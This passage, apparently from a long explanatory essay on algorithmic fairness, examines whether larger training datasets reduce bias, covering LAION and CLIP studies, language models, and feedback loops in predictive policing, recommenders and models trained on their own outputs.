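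Zhioua and colleagues accept that more data can help in face recognition, because a program needs pictures of darker-skinned women to learn what they look like, and each correctly labeled picture adds accurate information. In lending or hiring, new cases may instead repeat a pattern that the builder does not want the model to use.

Detecting the harm also depends on the test labels. In the experiment with changed labels, the researchers altered only the training data, so they could see the harm by testing the models against the original labels. A company whose managers underrate women usually has no labels free of that bias to test against.

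## Image and text collections taken from the web

Builders of image models can get more data far more easily than a bank can. They copy more of the web, where billions of pictures already come with text that a website's author wrote. Many train on collections that the non-profit LAION assembled this way. LAION-400M has about 400 million pairs of pictures and captions, and LAION-2B, the English part of the later LAION-5B, has 2.32 billion. The OpenCLIP project offers models of the same design trained on each collection, so researchers can compare a model with one trained on nearly six times as many pairs.

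### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

CLIP, the OpenAI model that many dataset builders use to filter pictures, has two networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a caption is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

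In training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions. Call the list for picture *i* *v*_i and the list for caption *j* *e*_j. Training reduces this quantity for each picture:

−log [ exp(cos(*v*_i, *e*_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(*v*_i, *e*_j)/τ) ]

The fraction is the probability that CLIP assigns to the picture's own caption out of all the captions in the batch, and τ determines how sharply the probabilities favour the closest match. A second term does the same for each caption over all the pictures. CLIP isn't given labels for anyone's race or gender, but it learns any links between people's appearance and the words that tend to come with their pictures.

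To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each label, such as "a photo of a criminal", and CLIP selects the caption most similar to the picture. The usual formula multiplies the similarities by 100 before converting them to probabilities, so small differences in similarity can produce large differences in probability. If one of eight captions has a similarity of 0.25 and the other seven have 0.23, the first gets a probability of e²/(e² + 7) ≈ 51% and the others get about 7% each.

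### A cut-off set by hand

LAION's makers collected image-text pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used an OpenAI CLIP model to score how well each text matched its image. They kept the pairs that scored above a cut-off. For LAION-400M, they set the cut-off at 0.3 after trying several values and having people judge how well the captions fitted. They wrote that 0.28 or 0.29 "also seemed okay in many cases", but chose 0.3 to be cautious. For LAION-5B, they lowered the cut-off to 0.28. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) find the reason for the change unclear and suggest that the makers may have wanted to pass five billion pairs.

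The cut-off is a value choice, because a lower one admits more material but also lets in captions that match their images less closely. LAION-2B is larger than LAION-400M and also has a lower cut-off, so a difference between models trained on the two collections could come from either change.

Birhane and colleagues took random samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger LAION-2B. They scored the captions with Pysentimiento, software that estimates how likely a text is to be hateful, aggressive or targeted at someone. It flagged 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B, an increase of about 15%. (The paper reports 12%, a cautious figure based on the margins of error.) If the samples are typical, LAION-400M contains about 1.2 million such captions and LAION-2B about 8 million.

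The software makes crude mistakes. One caption it rated as probably aggressive was a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers. Such mistakes inflate both figures, but they explain the increase only if harmless captions of this kind are more common in LAION-2B.

Birhane and colleagues suggest that the rate increased because the cut-off was lower, or because the search reached worse parts of the web. Either way, the added captions were of a different kind from the earlier ones. Adding more pairs from the same pages with the same cut-off would have left the rate about the same.

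### 597 portraits and eight labels

The same researchers then tested models trained on the two collections. They used portraits of 597 people from the Chicago Face Database, all with neutral expressions and the same grey T-shirt. The people had chosen their own race and gender from a short list. For each portrait, a model chose one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal and suspicious person.

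The table shows results for a large CLIP model with 428 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. The columns differ only in the training data and some training settings.

| | OpenAI's own 400 million pairs | LAION-400M | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone: "human being" | 13.4% | 18.6% | 9.4% |
| Black women: "criminal" | 22.1% | 21.2% | 41.3% |
| Black men: "criminal" | 20.4% | 14.0% | 77.4% |
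| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.3% | 73.9% | 75.4% |

A developer who looked only at the last row would conclude that the larger collection had helped a little.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues extended the test to 14 models. With more data, the large model's probabilities of calling Black and Latino men criminal rose by 65% and 69%, respectively. In smaller models, the same probabilities fell by 20% and 47%. These figures seem to be percentage points, since a 65% rise from 14% would give only 23%, not the 77% in the table. Animal labels became rarer with more data, though their scores were close to zero from the start.

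The test was narrower than its 14 models suggest. Ten were trained on LAION-400M, and several of those are the same model saved at two points in its training. Only four were trained on LAION-2B, and only one of those was large, so the alarming result comes from a single model. That model may also differ from its counterpart in more than its data, because Birhane and colleagues say that batch size and length of training probably influenced the results.

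The labels are also a problem, because seven of the eight are insults and few people would caption a portrait "a photo of a human being". CLIP picks the nearest caption even when all of them fit badly. OpenAI's own test included the same seven insults among other labels, and about 14% of pictures of Black people got one. In the Chicago test, OpenAI's model gave one of the seven to 87% of all the portraits.

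Birhane and colleagues concede that replacing "human being" with a synonym, or rewording the sentence, could reverse their results, but they answer that they used standard settings and an easy set of photographs and still found the harm hard to avoid. Their difficulty is a fair reason to worry about using such a model to label people, but a weaker reason to believe that the amount of data caused the change.

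Counting only the word "criminal" also makes the change look bigger. Across all the portraits, the share given any of the seven insults rose from 81% to 91%, while the probability of "criminal" rose by an average of 37.5 points. The models hardly ever chose "thief" or an animal, so most of the rise in "criminal" apparently came from portraits previously classed as "suspicious persons".

The large model trained on LAION-2B also classified 61% of white faces as criminal, compared with 77% of Black, 71% of Latino and 28% of Asian faces. (These figures seem to cover only men, because 77% matches the rate for Black men.) Part of the rise for Black men was therefore shared by most groups.

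### A second test with mixed results

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, compared small and large models trained on the same two collections. They used about 11,000 portraits from the FairFace set and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday scenes from the PATA set, and tested crime labels and adjectives for two kinds of trait, roughly warmth and assertiveness.

The group gap is a relative difference. If a model gives crime labels to 12% of Black men and 8% of white men, the gap is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5. For race, the measure is the average of the gaps between all pairs of groups. The measure does not show which group fares worse.

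According to the abstract, the larger collection increased bias, and the discussion adds that every measure moved in the wrong direction. The paper's table of results does not support this. These are its figures for crime labels, with LAION-400M first and LAION-2B second:

| Pictures and model | Gender gap | Racial gap | Share of all pictures given a crime label |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, small | 0.45 → 1.07 | 1.64 → 1.30 | 6% → 5% |
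| FairFace, large | 2.18 → 2.65 | 2.76 → 4.02 | 3% → 3% |
| PATA, small | 1.86 → 1.98 | 0.69 → 1.34 | 8% → 7% |
| PATA, large | 3.10 → 1.24 | 2.18 → 4.64 | 8% → 7% |

In the first row, the gender gap more than doubled while the racial gap shrank. Six of the eight crime gaps widened. Of the sixteen gaps for warmth and assertiveness, eight widened and eight narrowed, as one would expect if the size of the collection had no consistent effect.

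Crime labels did not become more common with more data either. The large model trained on LAION-2B gave them to 3% of FairFace portraits, yet a model with the same design and training data labeled 77% of Black men criminal in the Chicago test. Most of that difference must come from the photographs and the labels available to the model. Relative gaps are unstable when rates are this low. If two groups' rates change from 2% and 4% to 1% and 4%, the gap relative to the lower rate rises from 1 to 3.

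Changing the source of the data had a larger effect than changing its amount. With the large model on FairFace, the gender gap for crime labels was 0.23 after training on OpenAI's 400 million pairs and 2.18 after training on LAION's 400 million. The racial gap was 5.28 with OpenAI's data and 2.76 with LAION's. Averaged over the eight crime gaps, a change of source moved the gap up or down by 1.6, and a change from LAION-400M to LAION-2B moved it by 1.0. (The abstract says that LAION's data improve gender fairness and worsen racial skew. For crime labels, the table mostly shows the reverse.)

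The effect of model size also depended on the data source. On FairFace, moving from the small model to the large one cut the gender gap for crime labels from 1.19 to 0.23 with OpenAI's data but raised it from 0.45 to 2.18 with LAION-400M.

### What predicts bias better than size

A much larger comparison, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), also points to the source. It covers 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets of between 12 million and 5 billion image-text pairs. Its test measures how much closer a model places one group than another to pleasant words and pictures, without forcing the model to choose between labels.

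For each word or picture *w* that represents a group, let *s*(*w*) be its average similarity to pleasant things minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. The bias between groups *X* and *Y* is then

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* across both.

The dataset was the strongest predictor of *d*, while the model's design made little difference. Datasets filtered with a neural network to improve accuracy tended to produce more bias, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that such a filter excluded material unevenly.

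This does not quite rule out an effect of dataset size. Ghate and colleagues included the number of image-text pairs in their analysis, but size mostly varies with the choice of dataset, so the two effects are hard to separate. They also describe an earlier comparison of nine CLIP models by Berg and colleagues, in which larger datasets were associated with less gender bias.

More accurate models generally had stronger associations, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.8. Not all of these associations are prejudices. One of the strongest correlations (0.78) was for a test comparing musical instruments with weapons, and associating instruments more closely than weapons with pleasant things is unfair to no one.

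#### Words and people that appear together

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, looked for the feature of a dataset that predicts a model's bias. They used software to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million human figures in LAION-400M. They then took 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". For each word, they found the captions that used it, kept the pictures that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. This share measures co-occurrence, or how often two things appear together.

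Girrbach and colleagues compared this share with a model's gender bias, or how much closer it places the word to pictures of women than to pictures of men. A straight line through the 2,261 points accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in a CLIP model's bias, depending on the test pictures. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on parts of LAION-5B, it accounted for 63% and 64%. They summarise the result as 60–70%. A second list of words, with more general adjectives, gave weaker correlations.

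A larger collection is not necessarily fairer. If women make up 10% of the sailors in a collection, adding more image-text pairs from similar pages will leave that share about the same, along with any bias that results from it.

In LAION-400M, people who looked Middle Eastern appeared with crime words about three times as often as their share of the collection would suggest. People who looked Black appeared with them 51% more often than their share would suggest, and people who looked white 22% less often. A CLIP model could therefore have learned from these captions to link Black men with crime. However, the researchers could not establish that co-occurrence predicts racial bias in models, because too few captions combined the chosen words with people who were not white. Even two human annotators often disagreed about a person's apparent race.

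#### The same mix in a bigger collection

A larger collection could still reduce bias if it brought in a different mix of people. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) studied 79,902 faces, about half from LAION-2B and half from the multilingual part of LAION-5B. White people made up 50–60% of the faces and men 57–70%. Searching pages in other languages changed the mix very little. The multilingual part was slightly more varied in race and age but had an even higher share of men.

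The range for men also shows the limits of a large sample. Chance could shift the result by only about half a percentage point, but the two programs used to classify the faces gave results roughly ten points apart. Checking a million more faces would not show which program is right. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues add that an imbalance in a dataset does not translate directly into bias in a model.

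#### Two halves of one collection

Most of these studies compare models that others had already trained. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues trained their own on the 375 million pairs of LAION-400M that they could still download. They trained one model on all of these pairs and two more on the half that remained after removing near-duplicates, using a different removal method for each.

The first method kept the most unusual picture from each set of near-duplicates. The second used a list of 110 descriptions of people, which combined traits such as age, gender and skin tone, and kept the picture that best matched the description least represented so far. All three models were about equally accurate on ImageNet.

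The researchers then tested how well each model recognised 52 kinds of people, mostly by occupation, in a separate set of photographs. The table shows the absolute difference in the share of correct answers, in percentage points.

| | All the data | Half, ordinary method | Half, chosen for balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
| Gender gap, worst category | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
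| Skin-tone gap, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Skin-tone gap, worst category | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |

The balanced half did better than the ordinary half on all four measures and better than the full collection on two. The full collection did better on average gaps. The differences are small, and with only one model of each kind, some could be due to chance. But the two halves were the same size, so the difference between them cannot come from the amount of data.

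### Faint associations

Dataset size may matter most for associations too weak to show up in a small collection. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, tested 43 CLIP models for the snap judgements that people make about faces. Human-like impressions of traits that no photograph can show, such as trustworthiness and sexuality, appeared only in models trained on the largest dataset. Dataset size also predicted how closely a model's overall pattern of impressions resembled that of humans.

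Sampling error may explain this, because a slight lean is easier to tell from chance in a larger sample. If 52% of the captions that call a person trustworthy describe one type of face and 48% describe another, the difference could easily be chance among 1,000 captions but not among 100,000. The smaller collection gave its models some protection against this prejudice only because it recorded the prejudice poorly.

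Wolfe and colleagues also found that the more widely people in a society share an impression, the more strongly CLIP models reflect it. But their models came from three families that differ in more than the amount of data, so the largest dataset may also have been unusual in other ways.

### More text and bigger language models

Discussions of how larger data samples affect bias in language models often confuse the size of a model with the amount of text it learns from. A model's size is the number of parameters in its network, which developers choose separately from the amount of text. They usually increase both together, so comparing a small old model with a large new one does not show which change caused any difference in bias.

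Al Sahili and colleagues mostly cite evidence about larger models. In some of that research, larger language models sometimes produced less toxic text but could also entrench stereotypes about occupations. Other work linked larger models to less stable stereotypes. These findings do not establish how more training text affects a model of a given size.

To find out how a larger text sample affects bias, researchers could train a model with a billion parameters on 10 billion words, and an identical one on 100 billion words from the same source. They would also need a third trained on 100 billion words from a different source, since the source mattered so much for pictures. Each model would need several training runs, because two runs on the same text can differ by chance.

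Judging by the results for pictures, more text from similar sources would probably leave common stereotypes much as they were, while rarer ones might appear only in a model trained on the larger sample. A test of a finished chatbot could easily miss both effects, because developers usually train chatbots further on examples of good answers, which can suppress stereotypes learned from the original text.

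## Systems that produce their own training data

In a feedback loop, a system's outputs shape its later training data. For example, a bank's records cover only the borrowers its classifier approved. Similarly, some of the text that developers copy from the web comes from earlier language models.

In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the system's own decisions become part of the sampling function *s*, so gathering more data this way does not simply enlarge the original sample. If the bank wrongly turns away seasonal workers, next year's file will contain more salaried workers and no evidence that the rejections were wrong.

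Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police start with 6 crime records from the first and 4 from the second. One patrol goes out each day and adds one record for the district it visits.

| Where the patrol goes | Records after 100 days | First district's share |
|---|---|---|
| Always where records are higher | 106 and 4 | 96% |
| In proportion to records | 66 and 44 on average | 60% on average |
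| Wherever a coin toss sends it | 56 and 54 on average | 51% on average |

Under the first rule, an initial lead of two records decides where every patrol goes. The proportional rule never corrects the error either, though it looks fairer. The next record comes from the first district with probability 0.6, so that district's expected share of the records stays at (6 + 0.6)/11 = 0.6, and the same holds every day after. Only the coin toss brings the records closer to the truth, because past records don't affect where the patrol goes.

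### Drawing balls from an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues studied the proportional rule in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). They represent each record as a ball in an urn, with one colour per district. The colour of the ball drawn determines where the patrol goes. The ball is then returned to the urn, and another of the same colour is added if the patrol finds a crime.

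If the districts have equal crime, each district's long-run share is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting records. With 6 and 4 records, the first district's share averages 60% but typically varies by about 15 percentage points, and the second district ends up ahead in about one city in four. With 600 and 400 records, the first district's share would almost always settle within a few points of 60%.

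Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to another, all patrols eventually go to the second. Visits to the second district produce more crime records on average, and those records bring more visits, which produce still more records.

In this model, the shift towards the second district can be very slow. When the first district's records multiply by *g*, the second's multiply by roughly *g*^1.1. If the two start equal, the second district gets nine-tenths of the patrols only after the first district's records have grown about 3.5 billion-fold. The process is much faster when crime rates differ more or old records expire. In a simulation with Oakland data in which 1% of the urn's balls disappeared each day, every patrol ended up going to one of two neighbourhoods, although that neighbourhood had only 56.7% of their combined crime.

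The proposed correction is to discard a larger share of crime records from districts that are patrolled more. If 90% of patrols go to one of two districts, the police discard 90% of the records of crimes they discover there and 10% of those from the other. If both districts have the same amount of crime, each then contributes 9% of the original total. The police lose 82% of their data, but the remaining records more accurately represent how crime is divided between the districts.

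In simulations of PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will occur, this correction brought the forecasts close to the true ratio, though they remained noisy. Including crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback loop but did not remove it. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record minor offences more readily in one district, the correction will preserve that difference.

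### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime to select places to patrol for every day of 2011. For comparison, they used census data and a national health survey to estimate where drug users lived.

Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

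That twofold gap came from a skew already in the records, not from a feedback loop, because patrols had no effect on the records in this run. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's estimates increasingly concentrated crime in the places it had already picked. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation cannot show how fast a real loop would grow.

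In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum accepts that the comparison assumes people commit drug crimes where they live, but argues that the feedback result does not depend on where drug users live. Lum also answers the objection that PredPol does not forecast drug crime, explaining that drug crime was chosen because health surveys offer a check on police records.

### Real patrols

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler studied real patrols in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Whitcher notes in *Quantifying Injustice* that PredPol is based on research by Brantingham's team. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map of twenty small target areas. Each map came, at random, from either the algorithm or a human analyst.

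The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the algorithm's targeting and the analysts'. Arrests were about twice as common in the areas the algorithm targeted, but no more common relative to the amount of crime there.

This is good evidence about the immediate effect of replacing an analyst's map with the algorithm's, but weak evidence about feedback, because both kinds of map covered the same divisions and any skew that built up in the records could have affected both. The forecasts also used burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, so patrols influenced the data less than they would with drug arrests. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be warranted about systems that use data on arrests or on crimes that police can choose whether to pursue.

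Independent studies are rare because companies have not released their raw data, according to The Markup (2021). Its reporters examined forecasts that PredPol had delivered to police and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. A feedback loop could have produced these differences, but so could the original records. Telling the two causes apart would require knowing where officers actually went and how the next forecasts changed.

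### Popular items become more popular

Recommenders have a similar problem, because people can't click on a film they are never shown. Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to favour popular items even for users who would prefer others. It can arise however the builders weight clicks and replies.

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one based on the users' actual tastes.

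They used the Jaccard index to measure how similar two users' choices were. The index is the number of items both users chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people each watch ten films and have five in common, their index is 5/15, or about 0.33.

When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the effect faded. When they retrained the recommenders every round, all but the random one made users' choices more alike than necessary, without making users better off. Users who got the least from the recommendations generally ended up most like their nearest neighbours.

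Chaney and colleagues also measured how unequal items were in popularity, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items are equally popular and close to 1 when a few get all the attention. Two recommenders could make users behave alike to about the same degree while one concentrated attention on far fewer items than the other.

In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020), Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues ran three recommenders for 20 rounds, starting from about a million real film ratings, a quarter of them by women. In each round, simulated users accepted some recommendations, which became part of the next round's training data. The average popularity of the recommended films rose, and the share of films that appeared in anyone's recommendations fell. The genre mix in women's profiles moved further from its starting point than the mix in men's, and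 the two mixes became more alike.

However, the simulated users accepted a film based on its place in the list, whether or not it suited them. A real user can ignore a bad recommendation or search for something else, so the simulation probably exaggerates the drift. The system's record of the women's tastes changed, but their tastes stayed the same.

A feedback loop can also create a new imbalance. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) simulates a platform that starts with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. Dissatisfied users leave, and newcomers are more likely to come from whichever group is larger. The platform ends up with an unequal mix.

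### Larger logs from real users

More interaction data usually makes recommendations more accurate overall. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports this for 11 large datasets, with samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions. But its accuracy figures are averages over all users.

There is less evidence about gaps between groups of users. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) compares the effects of adding different kinds of users to the training data. Adding very active users with unusual tastes improved recommendations for niche users by up to 10%, and improved them for users overall more than adding any other kind of user did. More data can therefore help a minority, depending on whose behaviour it records.

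Retraining on newer data may not by itself close gaps in recommendation quality between user groups. In the tests in *Ensuring User-side Fairness in Dynamic Recommender Systems* (2023), these gaps stayed relatively high over time unless the training objective penalised them. The proposed penalty improved results for the disadvantaged group by an average of 2.06% and worsened them for the other group by 3.37%. Neither study isolates the effect of a log's size on the gap between groups.

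On the book site Goodreads, inequality in popularity between books was consistently high but fairly stable, especially after 2012, whereas in the simulations it keeps growing. Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand studied records of about 876,000 users from 2007 to 2017 in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time* (2025). By 2011, when the site introduced algorithmic recommendations, the share of interactions involving books by women had risen from about 30% to just over 50%. It changed little afterwards. There was no comparison site without recommendations, so other changes may have hidden an effect of the algorithm.

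Long-run tests of remedies are also scarce. In *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025) screened 347 papers and found 24 that tested a remedy over several rounds of simulation or on live users. Only six of those reported both fairness and performance.

### Models that learn from model outputs

Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), show that when models label part of the training data for later models, bias stays limited if their labels keep about the same proportions as the data they learned from. Suppose a dataset has pictures of women in hospitals who could be either doctors or nurses, and two-thirds of the labels are "nurse". A model that always picks the most likely label will label them all "nurse", while one that labels a random two-thirds of them "nurse" will keep the original proportion.

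Taori and Hashimoto call a training method consistently calibrated if the bias of a model's outputs stays, on average, within a small amount δ of the bias in its training data, whatever labels those data contain. In each round, people label *m* new examples and the model labels *k*. If δ does not grow as the dataset does, the model's outputs never drift from the original human data by more than

δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

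The limit exists because new human labels dilute the error. Suppose the data are off by *b* and the model adds δ. New data are then off by (*b* + δ) × *k*/(*m* + *k*) on average. The drift stops when this equals *b*, so *b* = δ*k*/*m*. Adding the model's own δ gives the limit, δ(1 + *k*/*m*). If δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when models label half of the new examples and 5 points when they label 80%, but there is no limit without new human labels.

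The researchers tested this on a set of pictures, half of which showed dogs, and enlarged the set tenfold over 90 rounds. Models labelled 80% of the new pictures, yet the share that the model called dogs rose by only 0.8 points, and accuracy improved by 1.6 points. The bias grew more when the researchers kept the training set at its original size, so in this test the extra data slowed the feedback loop even though models had labelled most of it.

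The results were much worse in a test with gender labels. In pictures of activities that mostly showed women, 70% of the human labels were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. Because δ was already 20 points, the formula gave no useful guarantee. After 16 rounds, the model predicted "female" 97% of the time when models labelled 80% of new pictures, and 95% when they labelled half.

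#### Experiments with language models

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin repeatedly trained a small language model on biographies it had partly written itself (*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, 2026). Each synthetic biography began with words from a real one. The researchers then tested how well the model recognised the professions of real men and women. Over five rounds, an index of the gap between men and women rose from 13.2 to 19.4.

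When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the index rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. The model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give, so the gap probably narrowed because the model was getting worse for everyone.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before general ability does. The first round supports this, since the gap widened while the knowledge score barely moved in the version with real openings. Later rounds damaged both fairness and general ability.

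Bias can fall as well as rise when a model builds on its own output. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025), Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues had a model write new prompts from its earlier ones for three rounds, without retraining it. On one measure, bias rose from 0.080 to 0.109 in the run that started low and fell from 0.273 to 0.203 in the run that started high. The researchers infer that bias settles between 0.11 and 0.13, but the run that started high was still well above that range. On a second measure, which counted stereotyped pairs of pronouns and jobs, bias in that run hardly changed.

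In model collapse, repeated training on synthetic data erases rare kinds of output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites findings that the result also depends on the quality of the first model, the share of real data kept and the growth of the sample. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), Qiao, Du and colleagues show that filtering synthetic data against an incomplete local dataset speeds up the loss of rare cases. A hospital with few patients from some group might therefore discard realistic synthetic records of that group because they look unusual.

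### Paying to look elsewhere

A system explores when it makes some decisions partly to learn what would happen. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) proves that a recommender which explores too little can serve the majority perfectly while giving minority users popular items they don't like. It also suggests that majority users could help them by giving higher ratings to items the minority prefers.

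Exploration corrects the bias only if the builder adjusts for each district's chance of being visited. Suppose the patrol in the opening example goes where records are higher on 90 days and follows a coin toss on the other 10. On average, the records would then be 101 and 9, so the first district would still have 92%. But the patrol's daily chance of visiting was 95% for the first district and 5% for the second. Dividing each district's new records by that chance gives 95/0.95 = 100 and 5/0.05 = 100, which is correct because crime is equal in the two districts. This adjustment needs some visits to the second district, and with only about five, the estimate there could easily be 50 or 150 in practice.

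For the bank, exploration means lending to some people it would normally refuse. Suppose it picks 100 of them at random. If 30 default at a cost of $4,000 each and the other 70 bring in $500 each, the experiment costs $85,000 and yields a default rate of 30%, give or take 9 percentage points. Halving that margin would take four times as many loans and cost about $340,000. If a minority made up a tenth of the people refused, the first experiment would include only about ten of them, too few to learn much about the group. The bank would still learn something about the people it refuses that it could not learn from a million more loans approved in the usual way.

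How much an institution should explore to gain such knowledge is a value choice, and the burden sometimes falls on other people. Random patrols subject more residents to police attention, and a borrower who defaults may be worse off than if the bank had refused the loan. Exploration, like the correction for PredPol, does not remove label bias.
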